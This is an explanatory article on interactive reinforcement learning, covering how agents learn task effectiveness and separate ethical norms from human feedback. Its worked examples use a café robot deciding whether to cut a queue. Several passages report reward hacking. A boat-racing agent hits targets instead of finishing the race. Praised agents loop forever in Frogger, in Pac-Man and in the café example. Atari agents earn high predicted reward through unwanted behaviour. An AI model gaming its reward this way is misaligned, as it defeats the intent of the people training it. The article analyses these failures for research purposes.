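# Teaching a learning agent its task and its ethics through separate human feedback

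## What do task feedback and ethical feedback tell a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person also watches the agent and reacts to what it does, and the agent changes its behaviour in response. Designers of these systems usually assume that the person's reactions concern how well the agent is doing its task. People also object to how an agent behaves even when it succeeds at the task, and some researchers have given them a separate way to do so. It is not obvious how much an agent can learn from this separate feedback, or whether what it learns amounts to a set of values distinct from its task reward.

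### States, rewards and returns

A customer sends a café robot to fetch a drink, and the robot finds a queue at the counter. The *state* is the situation it faces: the people in line, its own position, and the order it carries. Its possible *actions* are to cut in at the front, ask to go first, or wait its turn. A *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action, either by naming one or by giving each a probability. After each action, the state changes and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

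Rewards often come late. The robot may earn 10 points on delivering the drink and nothing on the way, so it needs some means of comparing an action that pays soon with one that pays later. The usual means is the discounted return, which adds up all rewards from time $t$ onward and shrinks each according to its distance:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery three steps away is worth 7.29 points now, and one ten steps away is worth 3.49. Queueing therefore lowers the present value of a delivery by delaying it, even though nobody subtracts points for queueing.

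A *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. An *action value* is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the action's value minus the state's value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains it as how much better it is to take the action once than to follow the policy throughout. If cutting in, asking and waiting have action values of 9, 6 and 4, and the robot picks each a third of the time, the state is worth 6⅓. Asking then has an advantage of −⅓, so it is slightly worse than what the robot does on average. If the robot only ever waits, the state is worth 4 and asking has an advantage of +2. Whether an action counts as an improvement therefore depends on how the agent already behaves.

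### A person in the loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward function before training starts and doesn't intervene afterwards. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes learning as interactive when a person observes the agent's behaviour and uses feedback to adjust some part of the algorithm: the reward, the policy, the way the agent explores untried actions, or its value estimates. This feedback can help when the environment rewards the agent only at the end, as in chess. It can also help when the reward function misses what the designer had in mind, because a person watching the agent can notice the problem. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi give the example of an agent that was supposed to race a boat but learned to hit targets along the track instead, because the targets scored more than finishing did.

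Her objection would be *evaluative feedback*, a judgment of what the agent has just done, given as a plus, a minus or a score. She doesn't need to know how to do the task to give it; as *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, she only has to recognise whether the action was right. With *advice*, she names the action the agent should take in its present state. In a *demonstration*, she performs the task, and the agent treats her choices as examples of good behaviour. In a *preference comparison*, she picks the better of two stretches of behaviour. She can also *correct* the agent by changing part of what it did.

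*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options, so a demonstration by a perfectly rational teacher implies that no alternative was better than the path she took. The form of the feedback does not determine what standard she used. A person can demonstrate the quickest way to fetch a drink or the most considerate one, and she can compare two trips to the counter for speed or for manners. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a household robot whose owners want it to stow objects in the right places and also to avoid certain behaviours. The owners might teach both by commenting on what they see.

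### Ineffective and unacceptable actions

An action is ineffective when it does little for the task, and unacceptable when people object to it as conduct, regardless of how much it helps with the task. In the café, the quickest action is effective but unacceptable, because people in the queue would resent it. The robot's scores below are invented and stay the same throughout.

| Action | Effectiveness | Ethical cost | Acceptable? |
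|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 9 | 2 | No |
| Ask to go first | 6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Wait | 4 | 0 | Yes |

Higher effectiveness and lower ethical cost are better. Asking has a small ethical cost because it puts some pressure on the person at the front, who can still refuse. The columns have no common unit, so subtracting the 2 from the 9 is meaningless until someone decides how much effectiveness a unit of ethical cost is worth.

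Real judgments about queues are more complicated than this. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) reports how people judged a range of queue-jumping cases. A simple rule, such as letting people cut in if they don't want the main service, could not account for the variation in their answers. According to *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), the study presented 403 people with scenarios set in a deli, a bathroom line, an airport and a classroom. The scenarios varied how long the newcomer would delay the line, how badly off he would be if he had to wait, and whether he wanted the same service as the others. In one, a diabetic customer urgently needed sugar. The ethical cost of cutting in therefore depends on the state as well as the action, and the robot's value of 2 applies to an ordinary errand.

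If ethical feedback is kept separate from the task reward, either can change without the other having to be recalculated. A designer could instead combine them by subtracting points from the task reward when the robot pushes into the queue. If she knew the right penalty, the robot would behave well in the café she had in mind, but the combined number would hide its two parts. If the customer suddenly needed the drink sooner, cutting in would become more effective but no less offensive to the people in the queue, and someone would have to work out the total again. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018) start from this separation in *Ad hoc Teamwork and Moral Feedback*. They observe that most work on aligning agents with human values attributes the problem to a badly specified goal, inadequate constraints or missing human knowledge. They assume instead that the person has specified the goal precisely,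 and add a layer of morality on top of it.

### Three meanings of an ethical function

The added layer has to be some function of states and actions, and the literature offers three different candidates.

The simplest is a *permissibility function*, which returns yes or no for an action in a given state. In the café it returns no for cutting in and yes for both asking and waiting. It doesn't distinguish between the two permitted actions, although asking imposes on somebody and waiting does not. Alkoby and colleagues chose this form and acknowledged that it gives the same answer for killing a person and stealing a dollar, even though killing is more immoral.

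An *ethical cost* is a number for how objectionable an action is, here 2, 0.5 and 0. It holds more information than the permissibility function, because any limit between 0.5 and 2 converts the costs into the correct yes-or-no answers, but those answers aren't enough to work out the costs. Providing costs takes more work, since the person has to grade misconduct as well as recognise it.

Both of these functions concern only the current action, while an *ethical value function* also includes the cost of later ones. It is the return formula with ethical cost in place of reward, so it gives the discounted cost that the agent can expect from now on if it takes an action and then follows a given policy. Despite the name, a high ethical value is bad. Suppose that after the counter the robot goes to a second queue, for milk, and that its policy is to cut in there. Waiting at the first queue has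 an immediate cost of 0. If cutting in at the next step has a cost of 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, the ethical value of waiting at the first queue is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the policy were to wait for the milk too, that value would fall to 0, even though the immediate cost would be the same.

It is not always clear which of these functions a person's feedback describes. Someone who frowns at the robot may be reacting to what it did or to what she thinks will follow. Alkoby and colleagues met this problem when they tested their method in a multiplayer version of Tetris and had to define harm to a teammate. To account for long-run harm, the person giving feedback would have to consider every possible board over the next several turns and its probability. The researchers assumed that people do not do this during a game, so they limited moral feedback to immediate effects. That assumption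 is reasonable for Tetris. But they also say that human trainers have a model of the long-term effects of behaviour when judging whether it is effective, and they do not explain why trainers would not use that model when judging whether it is right.

### What "bad robot" leaves open

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) lists interpreting evaluative feedback correctly as one of the main challenges for machines that learn from it. Timing is part of the difficulty. People respond after a delay, and as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note, a response may refer to a single state or to a whole sequence of them. Even with perfect timing, an agent that receives one signal cannot tell which standard the person had in mind.

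Suppose the robot cuts in and the customer at the table calls out "bad robot". She might say this because going to the front serves the errand poorly or because she objects to the conduct, so the robot can't tell whether the manoeuvre's effectiveness should be lowered from 9 to 3 or left at 9.

An agent that keeps only one score for each action cannot record the second explanation, so it lowers the 9. After enough scolding, the score falls below the 6 for asking, and the robot begins to ask. This is the behaviour everyone wanted, but the robot has learned it for the wrong reason, that going to the front is a bad way to fetch drinks. If a row of delivery crates replaces the queue, going round them offends nobody and is still the quickest way to the drink. The robot will nevertheless line up behind the crates until somebody corrects it.

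The robot can also mistake criticism of its effectiveness for a moral rebuke. An impatient customer may call out "bad robot" while the robot is waiting its turn, an action with an ethical cost of 0 and a low effectiveness of 4. If the robot takes every rebuke as moral, it will treat waiting as forbidden, as it does cutting in. Asking is then the only action left, and once the person at the front refuses, the robot has no permissible action. To rule out such dead ends, Alkoby and colleagues assume that every state offers at least one moral action. That assumption is about what people actually find acceptable, so an agent that misreads them can still get stuck.

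A finer scale does not remove the ambiguity. If the customer gives a single overall score and subtracts 2.5 points of effectiveness for each unit of ethical cost, cutting in scores 9 − 5 = 4 and waiting scores 4 − 0 = 4. The robot receives the same number for a fast, rude errand as for a slow, polite one, so it cannot work out either column of the table from that number alone.

With two feedback channels, the customer could mark cutting in as good for the errand but bad as conduct, and the robot would store the two judgments separately. This helps only to the extent that she separates them herself when she presses the buttons.

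### The proposal of a moral channel

The idea of a separate moral channel goes back to a project on teamwork. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* included an award to Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas. The institute's *Ad hoc Teamwork and Moral Feedback* (2023) lists the recommended amount as $200,000. Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation among agents that could not agree on a plan beforehand. People do this in pickup soccer games, and robots may need to do it in an earthquake rescue. In his abstract, Stone argued that researchers in the field had so far ignored the morality of what such agents do. He proposed that human teammates give an agent negative feedback whenever it takes an action they consider morally bad, so that it develops an "inner-conscience".

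Stone called the method M-TAMER, for "Moral-Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It extends TAMER, an earlier method in which an agent learns a task from a trainer's running judgments, on the assumption that trainers give feedback to make the agent more effective. Stone, Alkoby and Rath drop that assumption and add a channel for actions that are "wrong even when they are effective". The agent learns two functions from the two channels: $H_e(s,a)$, a number for the effectiveness of action $a$ in state $s$, and $H_m(s,a)$, which is 1 if the action is moral and 0 if it is not. It then looks for the most effective action among those it predicts to be moral. In the café example, it would ask to go first, which has an effectiveness of 6, rather than cut in, which has an effectiveness of 9.

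Alkoby and colleagues use "moral" as shorthand for any societal norm, and they mention that trainers could use ethical feedback to teach social customs such as queueing. They make no claim to a universal morality. The agent learns whatever its own team considers acceptable and does not judge the team's choice.

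## How does an agent learn a task policy from human feedback?

M-TAMER's effectiveness function $H_e$ comes from earlier work on teaching agents a task, in which researchers disagreed about what a person means by "good". Suppose the café robot asks to go first and the customer presses a "good" button. The robot could treat the press as a score to predict, as evidence that asking was the right action, or as a sign that asking was better than what it usually does. Without the button, it could instead show her two trips to compare. Each approach leads to a different algorithm, and an ethical channel built on the same algorithm would rest on the same assumptions.

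### Predicting the trainer's score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced the original TAMER. They suppose that the trainer has some function $H(s,a)$ in mind, the score she would give action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns an estimate of it, $\hat H$, and ignores any reward from the environment. At every time step it does the following:

1. It adds up the feedback $h$ that the trainer has given since the last step.
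2. If $h$ is not zero, it computes the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$ for the action it has just taken and adjusts the model to reduce that error.
3. It observes the new state and predicts a score for every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

If the robot predicts a score of 1 for asking and the customer gives 3, the error is 2. A model that keeps one number per action and corrects a tenth of each error would raise its prediction to 1.2. The model doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped because they were satisfied. The agent doesn't need to try actions at random. If the trainer keeps punishing the action with the highest predicted score, that score eventually falls below another action's, and the agent tries that action instead. This way of exploring fails when there are good actions that the trainer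 doesn't know about.

An ordinary reinforcement learner works out which earlier actions earned a late reward by passing value back from later states to earlier ones. TAMER skips this step. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads by the time she judges it, so her score is a direct label on the action. Learning $\hat H$ is then supervised learning, or fitting a function to labelled examples. Adding up predicted scores over the future would add work for no gain and count the same consequences twice. This argument depends on the trainer's foresight, and Knox and Stone left for later work the tasks in which she can't judge promptly because the behaviour is hidden or its results come late.

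A prompt judgment can still be hard to match to an action. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks between two hills to gather speed, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. No trainer can score single actions at that rate, so Knox and Stone divide each score among the recent ones:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here $f$ is the probability density of the trainer's delay in responding. The $i$-th most recent action began $t_i$ seconds ago and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds ago, and its credit $c_i$ is the probability that she was responding to it. For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds ago. The one before it, which began 0.30 seconds ago, gets 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

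Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, using one key for praise and another for criticism. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers without a computer-science background to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training. After two practice runs, the agents averaged 65.89 lines per game by the third game. An earlier program that learned from the game's own reward needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines.

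With enough games, however, other programs played far better. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, though it had learned nothing in the first 500. Most human trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. Human scores spared TAMER many early mistakes, but in Mountain Car its lead over a standard algorithm tuned for 20 episodes lasted only five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well.

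Knox and Stone's agents described each state with a short list of hand-made features. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used a deep neural network that reads the screen instead. For each pair of a recent action and a piece of feedback, they minimize a weighted squared error:

$$\ell = w\,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

The weight $w$ is the probability that the feedback refers to that action, now allowing for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. To keep the training short, the researchers first taught part of the network to compress two screen images from 51,200 numbers to 100. They also stored old feedback and reused it for further updates. Fifteen minutes of feedback produced an agent that played the Atari game Bowling better than people, often including its own trainer. Several earlier deep learning systems had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

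### Counting votes for an action

A TAMER agent uses the size of each score, although in the end it only needs to know which action comes out on top. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), drop the size and read feedback as a "right" or "wrong" label on the action. Their algorithm, Advise, has a single setting: $C$, the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. Let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal is then

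$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the agent initially gives the action a 0.5 probability of being optimal. For an optimal action, each "right" has probability $C$ and each "wrong" has probability $1-C$. For any other action, these probabilities are swapped. Each "right" cancels a "wrong", so only the difference $\Delta$ matters. With $C = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 2$, the result is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Three "rights" and one "wrong" give the same result as two "rights", while two "wrongs" give about 0.06. If $C$ is 0.5, the labels are random, and the formula returns 0.5 however many the agent collects.

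This treats each action separately, so several could be optimal. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher has one best action in mind, in which case praise for one action also counts against the others:

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

Suppose the café customer has labelled asking "right" twice, labelled cutting in "wrong" once, and never commented on waiting. With $C = 0.8$, the three actions get weights of 3.2, 0.05 and 0.2. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives probabilities of about 0.93 for asking, 0.01 for cutting in and 0.06 for waiting.

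The agent also learns from the environment's reward. It uses Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action rather than a single estimate. The agent samples from these distributions many times and counts how often each action has the highest value, which gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi_R$. It then multiplies the two sets together and rescales the result. If the probabilities from experience alone are 0.6 for cutting in, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for waiting, the combined probability of asking is about 95%.

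### Praise as reward, and the loops it creates

A simpler way to combine the two sources, called reward shaping, is to turn "right" into a positive reward and "wrong" into a negative one, then add them to the environment's reward. According to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), researchers first used people's critique directly as a reward and later found that it worked more efficiently as information about the policy.

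An agent that treats praise as reward may keep repeating a praised action instead of finishing its task. Suppose the robot is one step from the counter. Approaching earns 3 points of praise, backing away earns nothing, and collecting the drink on the next step earns 10 and ends the errand. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Stepping forward and back forever earns 3 points on every other step, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so an agent that maximizes its return will never fetch the drink. If the trainer took away a point for each retreat, the loop would be worth about 11.1 and the robot would finish, but she would have to notice the loophole first. A TAMER agent avoids this problem because it doesn't plan for later praise.

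*Potential-based shaping* adds extra reward without creating such loops. The designer gives each state $s$ a fixed number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. If the potential is bounded and is zero wherever the task ends, the discounted additions along any path from $s_0$ cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every path from $s_0$ therefore collects the same total extra reward, so the best policy stays the same. To give feedback in this form, a person would have to subtract the right amount each time the agent moved backward. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also covers only signals that stay fixed, whereas feedback shifts during training.

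Griffith and colleagues saw these loops when they tested reward shaping. When labels were rare or inconsistent and a "right" was worth more than 1 point, their agent could loop forever in Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost chased it away.

Feedback can also influence which action the agent chooses without changing the reward. Knox and Stone, in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), studied how to add environment reward to an agent that already had human feedback. Griffith and colleagues report that Knox and Stone's work on such combinations compared eight strategies, two of which consistently did best. *Action biasing* adds a weighted human score to an action's estimated value, but only when the agent chooses an action. *Control sharing* has the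 agent take the action with the best human score some of the time. In both, the human influence fades over time at a rate the designer sets.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with these two strategies and with reward shaping in small versions of the two games. They simulated the teacher with a hand-made table of correct actions, so they could vary how often an action got a label and how often the label was right. In the ideal case, every action got a correct label. In the moderate case, half of the actions got a label, and 80% of the labels were right. In a third case, only a tenth of the actions got a label, but every label was right. In a fourth, every action got a label, but only 55% of the labels were right. The scores below show the reward gained over 300 episodes relative to an agent without feedback. Zero means no improvement, and a negative score means feedback made learning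 worse.

| Method | Ideal, Pac-Man | Ideal, Frogger | Moderate, Pac-Man | Moderate, Frogger | Worst score with rare or unreliable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −2.87 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.47 |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Advise did not perform best in every test, but poor feedback rarely hurt it. This was partly because Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of $C$, while they tuned its rivals for ideal feedback and kept those settings in the harder tests. When they set $C$ to 0.55 in Advise instead of the true 0.8, most of its benefit disappeared. But the rivals also needed new settings for each game. In a larger Frogger with four cars, they did no better than an agent without feedback, while Advise still helped. The simulated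 teacher's feedback was immediate and applied to the right action, so the experiment does not show how well Advise handles delayed feedback from real people.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

Advise and TAMER both assume that a person's feedback on an action depends on the action and the state, not on how the agent has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise and treats).

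The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two rounds, it walked straight through the green squares, took a long detour around them, or took the shortest permitted path, depending on the worker's group. In the third round it took the detour in every group, so all the workers judged the same first step. Workers who had seen the dog walk through the green squares gave this step an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among those who had already seen the detour and −10.8 among those who had seen the shortest permitted path. An agent that considered only the step would have seen the same action both rewarded and punished.

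MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage is a good model of such feedback because it too depends on the current policy. For example, asking has an advantage of +2 for a café robot that always waits, but −3 for one that always cuts in. The advantage of an action also shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, much as trainers praise a pupil less as the pupil improves. The dog experiment fits this account only loosely. A dog that always takes the detour gains and loses nothing by taking it again, so the advantage is zero, yet the workers in this group punished it. The study shows that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour, but not that people calculate advantages.

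The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It has no model of the trainer. It holds a policy $\pi_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ set the probability of each action, and each piece of feedback $f$ changes these parameters directly:

$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha_t\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_\theta(s_t,a_t)}\,f_{t+1}$$

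Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves them in this direction and negative feedback in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\alpha_t$ sets the step size. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for the agent taking likely actions, and so receiving feedback on them, more often.

Suppose the robot has a numerical preference for each of its three actions, converts these preferences into probabilities with a softmax, and currently picks each action a third of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, one point of praise for asking raises the preference for asking by 0.1 × ⅔ ≈ 0.067 and lowers the other two by 0.033 each. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates lead to a policy that no small change could improve, though a very different policy might still be better.

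For robots that act quickly, the real-time version works as follows:

1. It draws an action from the policy and carries it out.
2. It reads the trainer's feedback and matches it to an action a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for her reaction time.
3. It adds that action's gradient to an *eligibility trace*, a running total in which older actions gradually fade.
4. It moves the parameters along the trace, in proportion to the feedback.

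MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The +4 had a slowly fading trace, so it rewarded a long stretch of behaviour. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two the trainer built up from parts.

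They traced one of TAMER's failures to the way it stores scores. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball with many rapid presses, which added up to a large score, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer praised this with a single press, and the robot moved forward. TAMER had predicted a larger score than one press, so it lowered its prediction for staying until moving forward ranked higher. Under COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used the strategies that COACH was designed for, so this case study doesn't show how well COACH would work for other people.

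The dog experiment also matters for ethical feedback. Suppose a customer praises a robot for asking to cut in when it used to do so without asking, but frowns when a robot that used to wait makes the same request. No fixed permissibility function matches her reactions, because they depend on each robot's past behavior. The study did not test whether moral judgments shift in this way, since its workers judged a dog's route.

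### Comparing two stretches of behaviour

Judging an action on its own requires some standard, and the standard can drift. A preference comparison asks only which of two stretches is better. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the usual procedure as a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, at first at random, and stores short segments of what it did.
2. A person, or a program in her place, sees pairs of segments and says which she prefers or that they are equal.
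3. The system fits a reward model to these answers.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the loop begins again.

The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to answers. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) writes as

$$P[\sigma^1 > \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)+\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\big)}$$

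Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two segments and $\hat r$ is the reward that the model predicts for each step. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 for one trip to the counter and 2 for another, the customer should prefer the first with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or about 0.73. Her answer becomes a pair of labels, $y = (1,0)$ if she preferred the first segment, and the system adjusts the reward model to minimize

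$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y(1)\log P[\sigma^1>\sigma^2] + y(2)\log P[\sigma^2>\sigma^1]\,\big]$$

If she chose the first trip, the loss is 0.31. If she chose the second, it is 1.31, and the model changes more. The model can't learn from a single answer which step made a trip good, so it learns this gradually from many comparisons of segments that share some steps and differ in others.

The policy then maximizes the discounted return under the learned reward, so later rewards affect the value of earlier states, which TAMER was designed to prevent. Learning this way takes much more practice. Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps, but Warnell and colleagues say that the method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied deep learning to comparisons, needed on the order of 10 million simulated steps while the person was giving answers.

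In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations to train agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agents beat a purely imitative learner in seven games and played better than people in two. The researchers also found cases of reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high predicted reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. Comparisons offer some protection against praise loops, since anyone who watches both clips can prefer the trip that ends with a drink, but they don't help if nobody ever sees the loop.

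The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding 5 to the reward for every step doesn't change the probabilities if the segments are equally long. A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore has no natural zero. The same would apply to a cost model trained by asking which of two segments is more harmful. It could learn that cutting in is worse than asking, but not whether asking is acceptable.

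### Reusable advice and ratings

All of these methods are limited by how much time people can give, so recent work tries to get more out of each judgment. Many interactive learners use a piece of advice only once. *Persistent advising* stores the advised action with the state, so that the agent can reuse it when it reaches that state again. In tasks with continuous measurements, though, the agent almost never reaches exactly the same state twice. An earlier fix, broad-persistent advising, sorted states into a few clusters and reused advice anywhere within a cluster. In one household-robot simulation, it sorted all the camera images into only four clusters.

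*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) replaces the clusters with a neural network. The network learns a compact code for each situation by learning to predict a teacher's actions from the last 16 states. The agent stores each piece of advice with the code for the situation in which it was given. When no new advice arrives, the agent retrieves up to five stored codes that closely match the current one and checks that the actions stored with them agree well enough. If they do, it can follow the majority or, where actions are continuous, the average. The probability that it follows old advice starts at 80% and declines over time.

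In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, exact matching reused advice 18 times on average, clustering about 6,000 times, and the new method about 28,000 times. Agents with the new method also learned faster early on. When Liang and Cruz increased reuse by accepting looser matches for a simulated four-legged robot, early learning sped up, but stale advice later kept the agent from settling on a good policy. The agent also remained sensitive to wrong advice when they lowered the advisor's accuracy from 100% to 90%, because the memory doesn't check the quality of advice. The advisor was a trained network, so the experiment provides little evidence about advice from people, who may advise less often and make different mistakes.

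In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) object that a comparison yields only one bit and doesn't let a person say that both segments are bad. In their method, R4, a person watches one segment at a time and puts it in an ordered class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". An earlier rating method needed a fixed range of returns for each class and pulled the predicted return of every segment towards the middle of its class's range. R4 only needs the predicted returns to be in the right order. It takes one segment from each class, ranks them by the return that the reward model predicts, and penalizes the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. R4 computes the ranks with a smooth approximation to sorting, so the system can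 calculate how to adjust the reward model to reduce the loss.

Kharyal and colleagues first tested R4 on six simulated movement tasks with computer-generated feedback. It ended with higher returns than all four rival methods in four tasks and learned faster than all of them in three. The researchers then had eight people rate clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both, with 100 clips per task. R4 learned faster and reached higher returns than the earlier rating method on both tasks. The participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even a study this small is unusual in the field. A review the researchers cite found that fewer than half of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors.

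Some of the eight participants used four rating classes and others as many as twelve. They also often gave different ratings to clips that had earned about the same reward from the environment. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people have preferences the environment's reward leaves out. But inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern, and with only one rating per clip, the reward model cannot distinguish such preferences from noise.

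## Can people give two kinds of feedback without mixing them?

A second channel helps only if people put the right judgment into each channel. The evidence on whether they do comes from experiments in which people had several things to tell an agent about its task. None of these studies concerns ethics, but they show that people often use a channel in ways its designers did not intend.

### One signal, several messages

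*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reported how 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The players could only send it a reward between −1 and 1, by dragging the mouse up for good or down for bad. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was supposed to be about that object. The instructions described both kinds of reward as feedback, and the learning algorithm ignored the choice of object.

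Players were supposed to give object rewards for whatever Sophie had just used, but for eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of these rewards were. Fifteen players also gave rewards for a bowl or tray that was still empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Nothing had happened to these objects yet, so praise for them couldn't be a judgment of progress, but it makes sense as a hint to pick them up. Many players said in interviews that they had used object rewards to point out what Sophie should or shouldn't use next. The algorithm, however, applied praise for an empty bowl or tray to Sophie's last action.

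The players also used rewards to encourage Sophie. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people felt bad about punishing the robot or thought praise would teach it better. They also suggest that people gave up on criticism because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. Broekens (2011) lists pure feedback, anticipatory feedback, attention guidance and mixtures of these among the signals people give to learning robots, and concludes that human feedback cannot simply be equated with reward.

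In a later experiment with 97 online players, one version of Sophie responded to clear criticism by reversing its last action when it could, for instance by putting down what it had just picked up. The criticism still lowered the action's estimated value. This version failed an average of 4.37 training attempts, compared with 6.94 for the standard version. A single press can therefore serve as both a judgment and an instruction, if the designer has guessed correctly that people mean both. It is harder to guess when someone means an ethical objection, as with the café customer's "bad robot".

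### What a guidance button changed

The researchers then gave players a separate way to guide Sophie. Right-clicking an object drew a yellow square around it, which meant "pay attention to this". Before each action, Sophie waited 1.5 seconds for a right click and, if one came, chose at random among the actions involving that object. Players still gave feedback with the left button, but could no longer direct it at particular objects.

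One group of players had both buttons and another had feedback only. The statistical tests imply 28 players in all. Their averages were as follows.

| Measure | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training attempts needed | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failures before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

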